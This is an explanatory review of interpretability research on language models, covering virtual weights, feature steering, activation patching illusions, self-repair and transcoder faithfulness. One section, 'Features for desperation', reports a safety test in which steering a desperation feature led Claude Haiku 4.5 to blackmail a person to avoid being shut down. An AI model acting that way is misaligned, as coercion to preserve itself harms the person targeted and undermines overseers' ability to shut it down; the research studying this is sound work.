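In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied interference in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They trained a transcoder for its MLP layer and computed all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between the model's tokens, positions, features and logits. They then measured a weight's *effectiveness*, which is the estimated amount that removing it changes the output probabilities, regardless of direction, and its *helpfulness*, which is how much removing it raises the average prediction loss. A harmful weight therefore has negative helpfulness.

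The model can complete ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so any effect this weight has makes the prediction worse. Training put little pressure on this weight because it is only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size drops "utions" from the top and puts "E" second, behind "T".

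Large weights can be helpful or misleading, so size alone doesn't distinguish the two. For example, a feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to Chinese punctuation and fragments of Chinese characters, which are helpful connections. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, found that useful and interference weights also overlap in size in small artificial networks, where the useful weights are known in advance. When they trained one such network from two different random starts, the useful weights were positive both times, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

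Most of the tiny model's virtual weights have little effect on its loss. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss from about 3.38 by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Identifying which weights are interference is harder. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average and 12.7% had no effect. The rest were harmful on average, although many averages were too close to zero for their sign to be certain. The total benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones. Interference therefore does limited damage to the model's predictions, but it can fill the top of a list of connections sorted by size.

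Turner and colleagues regard TWERA as a substitute for effectiveness that is easier to compute, and find related measures quite similar. Neither TWERA nor effectiveness shows whether a connection is helpful. Nearly all of the most effective weights are helpful, but moderately effective weights are a mix of helpful and harmful. This matters less when explaining a particular output, since a harmful connection that changes the output is still part of how the model computed it.

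The effectiveness measure has one advantage, which is that it credits a weight for keeping a feature off. One of the tiny model's features is active on line breaks in lists of code declarations. Its most effective weights from tokens include negative ones from other kinds of white space, which keep the feature from activating there. A list of only the positive connections would not explain why the feature is so selective.

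A one-layer model can't show how interference builds up over many layers, but interference probably also affects larger models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic found that many virtual weights connect features that are never active together in millions of tokens.

### Picking the feature that matters

To see whether the green example was typical, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group had similar examples and promoted tokens, but only one changed the answer to a particular prompt when the researchers multiplied its activation by a negative number. They asked Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer, and varied the information they gave it. It ranked each group six to ten times, with the features in different orders.

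The *normalised rank* of the effective feature is (rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1). It is 0 if that feature comes first and 1 if it comes last. A random ranking averages 0.5. The last column below shows the result as an average place among four candidates.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank | Place among four |
|---|---|---|
| None (random ranking) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Examples | 0.457 | 2.4 |
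| Examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 | 2.3 |
| Examples and downstream features ranked by TWERA | 0.381 | 2.1 |
| All three | 0.355 | 2.1 |

One group concerned the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", and three of its features appeared to be about blue. One feeds features for colours in general. Another feeds features for RGB triples, which specify a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue. Given this connection, its examples can also be read as being about those three colours together. The third feeds features for naming the colour blue, and only inhibiting this one changed the answer, from "blue" to "red".

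Adding the downstream features improved the ranking about seven times as much as adding the promoted tokens did. But even with all the information, Opus 4.7 scored much closer to random than to perfect, and ten groups is a very small sample. If a model ranked the four candidates in each group arbitrarily, but repeated that ranking each time it saw the group, its average score over ten groups would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.12, so even 0.355 could be luck. Comparing kinds of information on the same groups removes some of this noise, and the ranking did improve, as expected.

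Goel and colleagues grouped features that looked alike. The poor result for examples and promoted tokens is partly due to that choice, and it doesn't mean that these descriptions are nearly useless for features in general. Each group also contained exactly one effective feature. On a new prompt there might be several or none, and a ranking wouldn't show how many.

### Features for desperation

Goel and colleagues also used connections in a safety test of Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test, an AI assistant discovers that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the situation as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers wanted to know whether turning up a feature related to desperation could make the model blackmail the person instead.

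Several candidate features had similar examples and promoted tokens. One had connections that suggested experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others fed into features for merely discussing it. Adding the first feature's direction made the model blackmail a person, while adding any of the others had no effect.

Goel and colleagues take this as a sign that the feature helps cause behaviour motivated by desperation. As with the toxic persona feature, however, the experiment shows only what increasing the feature's activation can do to a model that otherwise refuses. The finding can still help auditors decide what to monitor, because if they find many features labelled "desperation", they can start with those connected to action.

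The lack of effect from the other candidates is weaker evidence. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) recommends testing each feature at a range of strengths, because its effect can change in kind as the strength increases, which a test at one strength may miss. It also recommends editing features together, since others can compensate when only one changes.

### Amplifying a sentiment circuit

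Researchers can steer a whole circuit as well as a single feature. *Uncovering Sentiment Analysis Circuit in Large Language Model* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigates why a model's judgement of whether a text is positive or negative depends so much on the wording of the prompt. Li, Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of SAE features for the task and amplified those features while the model ran. Lamsiyah and colleagues compare the results for Gemma-2-2B under four prompt templates on SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 100.

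| Prompt template | F1 before | F1 after amplification | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.29 | 82.48 | 37.19 |
| 2 | 68.53 | 83.52 | 14.99 |
| 3 | 80.33 | 86.61 | 6.28 |
| 4 | 86.43 | 89.39 | 2.96 |

The same circuit could therefore look very important or almost irrelevant, depending on the template. Li and colleagues suggest that the model represents sentiment consistently, but that some prompts don't activate the circuit enough and amplification makes up the shortfall. If so, the gain from amplification is smallest where the unedited model uses the circuit most, and ranking templates by gain would reverse the order of how much the model uses the circuit on each. Removing the circuit should show the opposite pattern, with the largest loss under template 4.

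The gains may also shrink because there is less room for improvement, though Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the results do not isolate this as the cause. The share of the gap that amplification closes depends on the highest score the model can reach. If it could reach a perfect score, amplification would close 68% of the gap under template 1 and only 22% under template 4. If its maximum were 90, the shares for the four templates would be 83%, 70%, 65% and 83%, with no steady decline.

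Activation patching could help decide between these explanations. An experimenter would run template 1 with the circuit's features set to their values under template 4. If F1 rose to about 86, that would indicate that the prompts differ because template 1 activates the circuit too weakly. Li and colleagues instead chose a strength that widened the margin between the labels' logits by a target amount on separate examples. That may push the features beyond any level a prompt produces.

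Amplifying the whole circuit at once doesn't test the connections between its features, and neither does the test of behavioural faithfulness. Testing a connection requires amplifying only the earlier feature and checking whether the later one responds as expected from the diagram.

### Choosing the next edit

Connections are most useful for deciding which edits to try. Virtual weights require no prompts, and the activation statistics for TWERA can come from text that wasn't chosen for any particular feature. An edit tests only one prompt at one strength, and nobody can try every prompt on millions of features. The hex feature's connections directly suggested asking the model for a hex code, which its promoted tokens, nearly all of them "green", gave little reason to try.

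*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence more systematically. It compares each feature's directions with the model's token embeddings, output matrix and next-layer attention heads, then tests each resulting prediction by ablation. It concludes that weights and activations provide complementary evidence about what a feature does.

Some predictions from weights fail. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a feature whose strongest connections to tokens were to "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of these tokens activated the feature when the researchers ran them through the model. A very strong connection from an earlier feature, which responds to the word "all", explained the first feature's activity much better. Both kinds of connection came from the weights, and the researchers had to run the model to find out which one mattered.

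A correct prediction about the output doesn't show which path the effect took. Inhibiting the hex feature may have changed the answer through the hex-digit features it feeds, or in some other way. To find out, one could inhibit it again while holding those later features at their normal values. If the answer stayed at 00FF00, the effect would depend on those features changing. If it still changed to 0000FF, the connections would have led to a prompt where inhibiting the feature changes the answer, but the change wouldn't depend on them.

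## How editing a single feature can mislead

An edit can change a model's answer exactly as predicted and still mislead us about how the unedited model reaches that answer. The edit may activate a pathway that is normally inactive, or put the model in a state it never reaches on its own. Removing a feature may also have little effect even when the model relies on it, because later layers compensate. In other cases, the feature represents more or less than its label suggests.

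### The right output by the wrong route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described the best-known false positive. It concerns patching along one direction instead of replacing a whole activation vector. If v is a direction of length one, the experimenter measures how far the vectors from prompts A and B extend along v, and moves B's vector by the difference:

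h′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

The patch can change the output only if the reading along v differs between the prompts and moving along v can affect the output. It can mislead because v may get these two properties from unrelated parts. One part, which Makelov and colleagues call *disconnected*, differs between the prompts but has no effect on later computation. The other, which they call *dormant*, could change the output but is equally inactive on both prompts.

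Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example with a vector of three numbers, where the output is the second number plus the third. The vector is (2, 0, 1) on prompt A and (0, 0, 0) on prompt B, so the output is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the difference comes entirely from the third number. If we patch from A into B along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the vector's component along that direction is √2 for A and 0 for B, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (1, 1, 0) to B's vector. The output for B becomes 1, as for A, although its third number is still 0.

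| Patched from A into B | Resulting vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| First number | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Second number | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First and second numbers | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Third number | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching one direction made from the first two numbers seems to transfer the answer, even though patching both numbers in full does nothing. The one-direction patch takes a difference that doesn't affect the model's output and writes half of it into a number that is normally inactive. Patching the parts separately, and then the whole component, shows that the apparent transfer is misleading.

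Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John sentences, where the model must track which name came first. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information to the residual stream, and name movers in layers 9 to 11 use it. The MLP in layer 8 is between them, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little to the task.

The researchers used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the output as intended. They ran it on the MLP's 3,072 neurons and, separately, on the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows the percentage of the right name's logit advantage over the wrong name that each patch removed. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

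| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP's second matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later. Most of the MLP direction's effect came from its component in those dimensions, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, a component counts as ignored if the three main name movers ignore it. The learned direction there passed both checks.

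The test sentences used new names, objects and templates, so overfitting does not explain the result. The researchers also found an MLP direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. A successful patch of this kind can therefore reveal very little about what the layer learned.

Sparse features could mislead in the same way, because an SAE's encoder can read one direction while its decoder writes another. In the example, a feature that read the first number and wrote to the second would track the difference between the prompts and steer the output well. SAE training discourages such a feature because writing to a number that is always 0 makes the reconstruction worse. DAS is instead trained to find an effect on the output. Searching a large dictionary for the features that steer best may reintroduce some of the risk.

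### Illusion or distributed representation

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations in a trained network naturally vary in directions that the next component ignores, so a good representation will usually have an ignored part. If the effect shrinks when an experimenter removes that part, that doesn't necessarily mean anything is wrong.

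A toy network from Makelov and colleagues illustrates the problem. It turns an input x into (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third. Both sides of the debate agree that the third number carries the signal. When the input is x = 1, patching in the third number from x = 5 raises the output from 1 to 5. But the direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the second piece alone raises the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the full increase, so the right direction appears to fail the test.

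That result depends on whether the remaining piece is rescaled to length one. Wu and colleagues leave it shorter, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it. With rescaling, the patched output is 5 and the right direction passes. However, the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too, because a network with a single output number responds to only one direction, and both remaining pieces lie along it. With or without rescaling, the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network. The test is more informative for an MLP layer that writes 768 numbers.

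Wu and colleagues also doubt the GPT-2 result. The MLP patch made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. A patch can remove about half of the logit difference without changing the prediction, for example by lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components often share a signal, so patching three components that each removed half of the difference would together flip the answer.

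A second experiment by Makelov and colleagues made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and removing the ignored part of the direction again eliminated the effect. The objection from Wu and colleagues is stronger here because each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it may only produce one particular answer.

Makelov and colleagues also raise the possibility that the MLP carries the name order in two directions whose contributions cancel, and that the patch disturbs only one of them. They consider this unlikely because they expect a misleading direction in nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Patching the whole layer can't distinguish a dormant route from a cancelled one, because it would have no effect in either case.

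Measuring the effective part of the direction without intervening is more useful. If the model uses that part, its value should differ clearly between sentences with different name orders. In GPT-2, it differed much less than the ignored part did, which supports Makelov and colleagues. Researchers can also check which components write to a direction and which read from it. The heads known to supply the name order write to the residual-stream direction, which has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects the name movers' attention. The similarity would be about 0.03 for random vectors.

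A further test would swap the names in the prompt while holding the effective part at its old value. If the model uses that part, the swap should change the answer less than it normally does. This tests whether the direction carries the effect of a natural change in the prompt, which patching along the direction alone does not test.

### States the model never reaches

The patched vector (1, 1, 0) matches neither of the natural vectors in the example. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that such mismatches are hard to avoid. Suppose that natural vectors fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. Exhaustive patching of this kind will eventually produce a vector outside the natural range,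 unless that range is a box aligned with the coordinates.

Grant and colleagues also measured this shift for DAS, SAE reconstructions, and patches that add the average difference between two groups of prompts. In all three cases, the edited vectors differed from natural ones more than natural samples differed from each other. Keeping the SAE's error term avoids only the part of the shift that comes from imperfect reconstruction.

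An unnatural vector does no harm if what is unusual about it does not affect later layers. It is misleading when it activates a *hidden pathway*, one that is inactive on all natural inputs in that context. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with two natural vectors for class A, which get positive scores, and two for class B, which score 0. Adding the average difference between the classes to the B vectors gives both a positive score, so the edit appears to work. But for one of the edited vectors, the entire score comes from a unit that is off for all four natural vectors.

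Projecting each edited vector onto the nearest mixture of class A vectors removes the effect, and Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the effect was artificial. But in this example the nearest mixture is the average of the two A vectors, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network also scores 0. An average of natural states can be unnatural, so the projection could also hide a real effect. A more direct test is to check which units the edit switches on and whether they are ever on in ordinary runs.

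An edit can also seem harmless in one context and change the output in another. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing edits in varied contexts and reporting how far they move the activations. They added a term to the training of distributed alignment search (DAS) that keeps patched vectors close to natural ones. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the divergence between the two without lowering accuracy. They caution that keeping the vectors close reduces the risk of activating a hidden pathway but does not eliminate it.

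*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, automates a check of this kind. It fits a normal distribution to each component's ordinary activations and flags a patched value if its Mahalanobis distance (its distance from the mean, scaled by the spread) exceeds 2. It then labels the patch harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the outputs.

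If the numbers in a vector follow a normal distribution, a typical vector of 512 numbers has a distance of about √512, or 23. Without rescaling, a distance threshold of 2 would then flag almost every natural activation. Setting the threshold from ordinary activations that were not used in the fit would avoid this. The size of an effect doesn't show which pathway produced it.

Strong steering can change a model's output by pushing a feature outside its natural range. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* reports that, for features selected by FDFI, pushes of five times a feature's maximum activation changed the model's top answer 30–68% of the time, depending on the model.

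*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* describes a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose effect changes in kind with steering strength. The feature is labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it is most active on such text. When asked about its identity, the unsteered model gave a disclaimer 87.5% of the time. Turning the feature up to a high strength reduced this to 0%. At half that strength, the model instead adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. In some settings, standard checks for repetition and length detected no breakdown even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. Testing several strengths, and measuring word variety as well as repetition, would detect both problems.

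The same paper suppressed three features related to philosophy, disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three produced placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers. As a control, the paper used random directions that changed the length and angle of the activation vector by similar amounts, and these produced placeholder text in 6 of 2,400 answers. The damage therefore depended on the directions and not just on the size of the edit.

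The paper concludes that the three features are jointly necessary for writing about concrete subjects. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the edit subtracts the same amount at every token, even where the features are inactive. The damage may come from pushing the model's activations far below their natural level in these directions. Setting the three features' activations to zero would be a better test of necessity.

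### Used features that look unimportant

Ablation also produces false negatives. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers from a model with 7 billion parameters while it recalled facts. The answer's logit usually fell by less than the removed layer's direct contribution to it. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, so it had not learned to compensate by training with parts missing.

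*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar compensation when single attention heads were removed on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. Compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

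The step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size may account for 30% of the repair. Suppose the final vector is (3, 4), with length 5, and the logit is the first number divided by the length, or 0.6. Removing a head that contributed (1, 1) leaves (2, 3), with length 3.61, so the logit is 0.55. If the divisor had stayed at 5, the logit would have fallen to 0.4. The smaller divisor therefore offsets about three quarters of the loss without any backup component. Researchers can detect this effect by holding the divisor at its original value.

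Other compensation comes from particular components. Gong and colleagues found that removing the three main name movers in GPT-2 small changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing these heads and the eight known backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Their method, which measures each head's effect before and after the main heads are removed, ranked a backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

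When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. They also removed the name movers while holding the heads identified by the method at their normal outputs, which sharply reduced the logit difference. This is the best direct evidence that those heads make the repair.

A single ablation can't show whether a later component switches on or was pushing the other way all along and now stops. To find out, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, removed a signal gradually. They studied four chat models judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to values between their normal one (dose λ = 1) and the one they take on the opposite statement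 (λ = −1). At each dose, they measured how much a later unit supported the verdict. Within this range, the contribution was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

A unit with a negative γ is a *counterweight*. For example, if "own" is 1 and γ is −2, the unit contributes −1 in the intact model and +1 when the core signal is gone (λ = 0). Someone who saw only the second result would think a backup had switched on.

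Of 81 later units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to the contributions at three doses predicted those at two other doses, typically to within 9% of the unit's range. In GPT-2 small's Mary and John circuit, seven of the ten heads that the edit could affect followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is the single explanation of self-repair, but their evidence is narrower than that claim. They selected units that promote or suppress words such as "true", and the straight line stops fitting beyond the natural range. Unit D in the toy network also showed that a real switch is possible. The difference matters because ordinary ablation can detect a counterweight in the intact model, but not a fully dormant backup.

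Counterweights are also relevant to the dispute about patching, because they are evidence that trained models contain signals that oppose each other. This makes the cancelling directions that Makelov and colleagues considered somewhat less implausible. However, a neuron that partly opposes an earlier layer is still very different from two directions in one layer that cancel almost exactly.

These experiments removed layers, heads and neurons, but later components can also compensate for an ablated sparse feature, because they read the residual stream whichever unit the experimenter edits. When ablating a feature has little effect, the experimenter can repeat the ablation while holding the suspected compensators at their normal values, or ablate them too. But holding every later component fixed would also block the paths through which the feature normally acts.

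### Concepts split or absorbed by features

The dictionary can also divide the model's information misleadingly. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss two such problems, citing Chanin and colleagues. In *splitting*, several features share one concept. In *absorption*, a specific feature also carries a more general property, so the feature for the general property stays off where one would expect it to be on.

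A sparsity penalty can reward absorption. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "cat" by two perpendicular directions of length one, and text about cats activates both with strength 1. A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs two activations of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature that points halfway between the directions can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of √2, about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower when the "cat" feature includes the animal direction and the "animal" feature is active only on other animals.

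If later layers use only the animal direction, ablating the "animal" feature has no effect on text about cats, which wrongly suggests that the model doesn't rely on that direction. Ablating the "cat" feature does have an effect, which could wrongly suggest that the model needs to recognise cats specifically. Both results are misleading even though the edits worked as intended.

One control is to train a probe for the general concept on the original activations and look for text where the probe detects the concept but the feature is inactive. One can then ablate the probe's direction and compare the effect with that of ablating the feature. If the concept is split across several related features, one can ablate them as a group. It also helps to repeat the analysis with dictionaries of different sizes, because a conclusion about the model should not depend on how finely the dictionary divides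 a concept.

### Edits that affect several concepts

Editing a feature that tracks one concept can also affect others. In 2025, Mueller and colleagues tested this with concepts such as sentiment, subject area and tense. Each SAE feature corresponded to at most one concept, but steering one generally affected several.

One possible reason that editing a single feature misleads is that its direction overlaps with those of other features. If two features have directions of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.6, pushing the state by 5 along the first also moves it by 3 along the second. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) argues that pushing along a feature in a crowded part of the dictionary also moves the state along its neighbours in this way. When the neighbours promote the same behaviour, a smaller push is enough to produce it. In the paper's illustration, a feature with many close neighbours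 crosses a refusal threshold at a much lower strength than an isolated one.

The steering strength needed to produce refusal is a poor measure of a feature's importance, because some of the effect may come from neighbouring features. To check, an experimenter can steer each neighbour separately and run the SAE's encoder on the edited state to see which other features have changed. Measuring several concepts after every edit would detect unintended effects more broadly, including those that arise only in later layers.

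### Features from random models and dictionaries

Some features look meaningful even though the model or the dictionary has learned almost nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two baselines that test for this. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on models with randomised weights and, in several settings, got overall interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead, which tests whether a good score requires a learned dictionary.

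The first result is less strange than it sounds, because even a random network gives each word its own pattern of activity. A feature can therefore respond to one word or a group of related contexts without the network having learned to use that information, and a description of when the feature is active may be accurate. The similar scores show that the metric doesn't separate structure in the text from computation that the model learned, but features of trained models may still be meaningful.

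The control is to run the whole procedure on a randomised model and a randomised dictionary, and to attribute to the trained versions only the results that exceed those baselines. Interventions need this control too, because Makelov and colleagues found that intervening on a direction in an MLP can change the model's output even when the MLP's weights are random.

Even a large ablation effect can reflect the dictionary more than a concept. In some models, a few *massive activations* are so much larger than the rest that one component dominates the variation in the activation vectors. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the features with the largest ablation effects often just reconstruct this component, and that these features differ between SAE training runs with different random starts. An experimenter who ranks features by ablation effect may therefore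 select ones that another training run would not produce.

Handling the dominant component separately during training made the top-ranked features more reproducible in the affected models. For an existing dictionary, the paper recommends selecting features that are both important and reproducible. But reproducibility doesn't establish what a feature means, because two dictionaries trained on the same activations could absorb "animal" into "cat" in the same way.

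## How a circuit can mislead

A circuit is a claim about the intermediate steps a model takes, but most tests of circuits compare only outputs. A circuit can therefore pass these tests even if the model takes different steps. The risk is greatest when the circuit is traced through a stand-in for part of the model, such as a transcoder, because the diagram then shows the stand-in's steps, which may differ from the model's.

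### A transcoder that memorises

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, shows the problem in a single layer. The layer takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each. Two ReLU neurons per number do this exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on this layer normally learns the same pairs of features. Olah then repeated one input, with 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else, until it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a "datapoint feature" that detects this input and produces the whole output for it, while the ordinary features for the three numbers shifted so that they stay off for it. The transcoder had memorised this input, although the layer itself treats it like any other.

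The sparsity penalty causes memorisation because the penalty is lower for one active feature than for three. Olah found that memorisation depends on how often the input is repeated, multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

Both mechanisms give the right answer on the repeated input, but they differ on nearby inputs. Suppose the datapoint feature has activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes that amount to each of the first three outputs. For (1, 1, 1) it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). If x₃ falls to 0.9 and no other feature responds, it gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), whereas the layer gives (1, 1, 0.9). A graph built from this transcoder would show each output depending on all three inputs, although each of the layer's outputs depends on only one.

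Olah tested a remedy that uses this difference. A layer's *Jacobian* is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input. In the example, the layer's slopes for the three numbers are 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, while the transcoder's are all 1. Olah added a penalty on the squared difference between the two Jacobians, which one can estimate with little compute by comparing responses to small changes in random directions. The datapoint feature disappeared, but the ordinary features for the three numbers remained slightly distorted.

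Olah does not present this as a complete solution. A transcoder could improve the match without explaining the model any better, by learning features with large weights that are barely active, which change the slopes with little penalty. A perfect match to the model's Jacobian may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other things, its Jacobian contains small effects from those other things, and a good explanation should leave them out.

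Transcoders that each cover one layer can diverge only a limited amount from the model, because they have to match it again after every layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can diverge more, because its features can write a later layer's output without reading what the earlier layer produced.

### Two steps collapsed into one

*Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, an early 2026 post on LessWrong, tests this on a network whose steps are known because the researchers set its weights by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first of its two MLP layers computes

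e = ReLU(a − b − 1),  f = ReLU(b − a − 1),  g = ReLU(c − d − 1),  h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. So e + f is 1 exactly when a and b differ, and g + h is 1 exactly when c and d differ. i is 1 only when both sums are 1.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features were active. Instead, eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four detect the four combinations that make the whole expression true, and write both the intermediate values and the final answer, i. The other four detect when one XOR is false and cancel the corresponding intermediate values. A graph from this CLT would show the inputs producing i directly. Separate transcoders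 for each layer reproduced the steps correctly, with second-layer features that read only e, f, g and h.

Editing e between the layers can test the two accounts. With a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, the network has e = 1, g = 1 and i = 1. Setting e to 0 after the first layer changes i to ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0. If i came straight from the inputs, as the CLT suggests, it would stay at 1.

Training favours describing a multi-step computation in one step. This usually takes more features, but the sparsity penalty depends on the features active on each input, and a large dictionary has room for many that are rarely active. Once an early feature is active, letting it write to more layers adds little to the penalty. In some CLTs the extra output directions add nothing. In others the penalty grows with the length of all the feature's output directions joined into one long vector. A feature that writes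 with length 1 to each of four layers then has a combined length of √4 = 2, while four separate features would have lengths totalling 4. For the same reason, training favours absorbing "animal" into a "cat" feature.

Commenters questioned how much this matters. One asked for inputs on which the CLT gives the wrong answer, and cared about unfaithful circuits only if they mispredict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers replied that two ways of multiplying can agree on every input and still be different procedures. Another commenter thought a one-layer CLT could be a faithful account of this task.

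In the example, a feature with activation ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) detects the combination used above, and three similar features detect the others. Together the four equal i on every input between −1 and 1, including fractions, so only an input outside that range can expose the shortcut. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 0, for example, the network gives i = 1 and the four features give 0. Either account can be used to predict outputs in the normal range, but someone choosing which component to edit needs to know which account describes the network's actual computation.

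### Shorter paths in language models

Real models offer only indirect evidence of such shortcuts, because nobody knows the true steps of their computation. The XOR study trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 small under matched conditions. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The study also examined Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries that other groups had trained. Nearly all of the CLT features' contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers, while the contributions of the per-layer transcoders' features were spread fairly evenly across layers.

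Ameisen and colleagues report that the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps in graphs from their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 10 million features and 3.7 in graphs from per-layer transcoders. A CLT that takes shortcuts would produce shorter paths, but a faithful one might too, because CLTs are meant to merge repeated steps into one early feature. The averages don't show how much of the difference comes from this harmless merging.

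One of Ameisen and colleagues' examples contains both kinds of shortening. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduces to features in layer 1. This avoids the risk that one missing feature in the chain will stop the trace. But in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features keep reinforcing each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if this reinforcement also happens in the model, their CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here.

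The XOR study found a larger disagreement in Gemma-2-2B, which has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer graph, features that promote forms of "sell" combine with verb-list features, which are active in lists of present-tense verbs and promote more such verbs. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb-list features and connects the answer mainly to features in the first two layers, as if the model looked up the memorised text.

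The verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 newly written prompts containing verb lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering them negatively changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. These results are good evidence that the model responds to these directions outside the memorised text, but weaker evidence that the unedited model needs them to produce "sell". The researchers concede that the CLT could be right about this prompt, and in the version presented at ICML in 2026 they call the evidence from language models preliminary.

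A more decisive test would block what a later layer receives from an earlier one. The behaviour should break if the later layer uses an intermediate result, but not if it only repeats a feature. The post also suggests changes to training, such as applying a separate penalty for each layer a feature writes to, or letting features write only to the next few layers. A commenter who had tried the first change on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were distributed across layers. Per-layer transcoders don't fully solve the problem either, since Olah's memorising transcoder covered only one layer.

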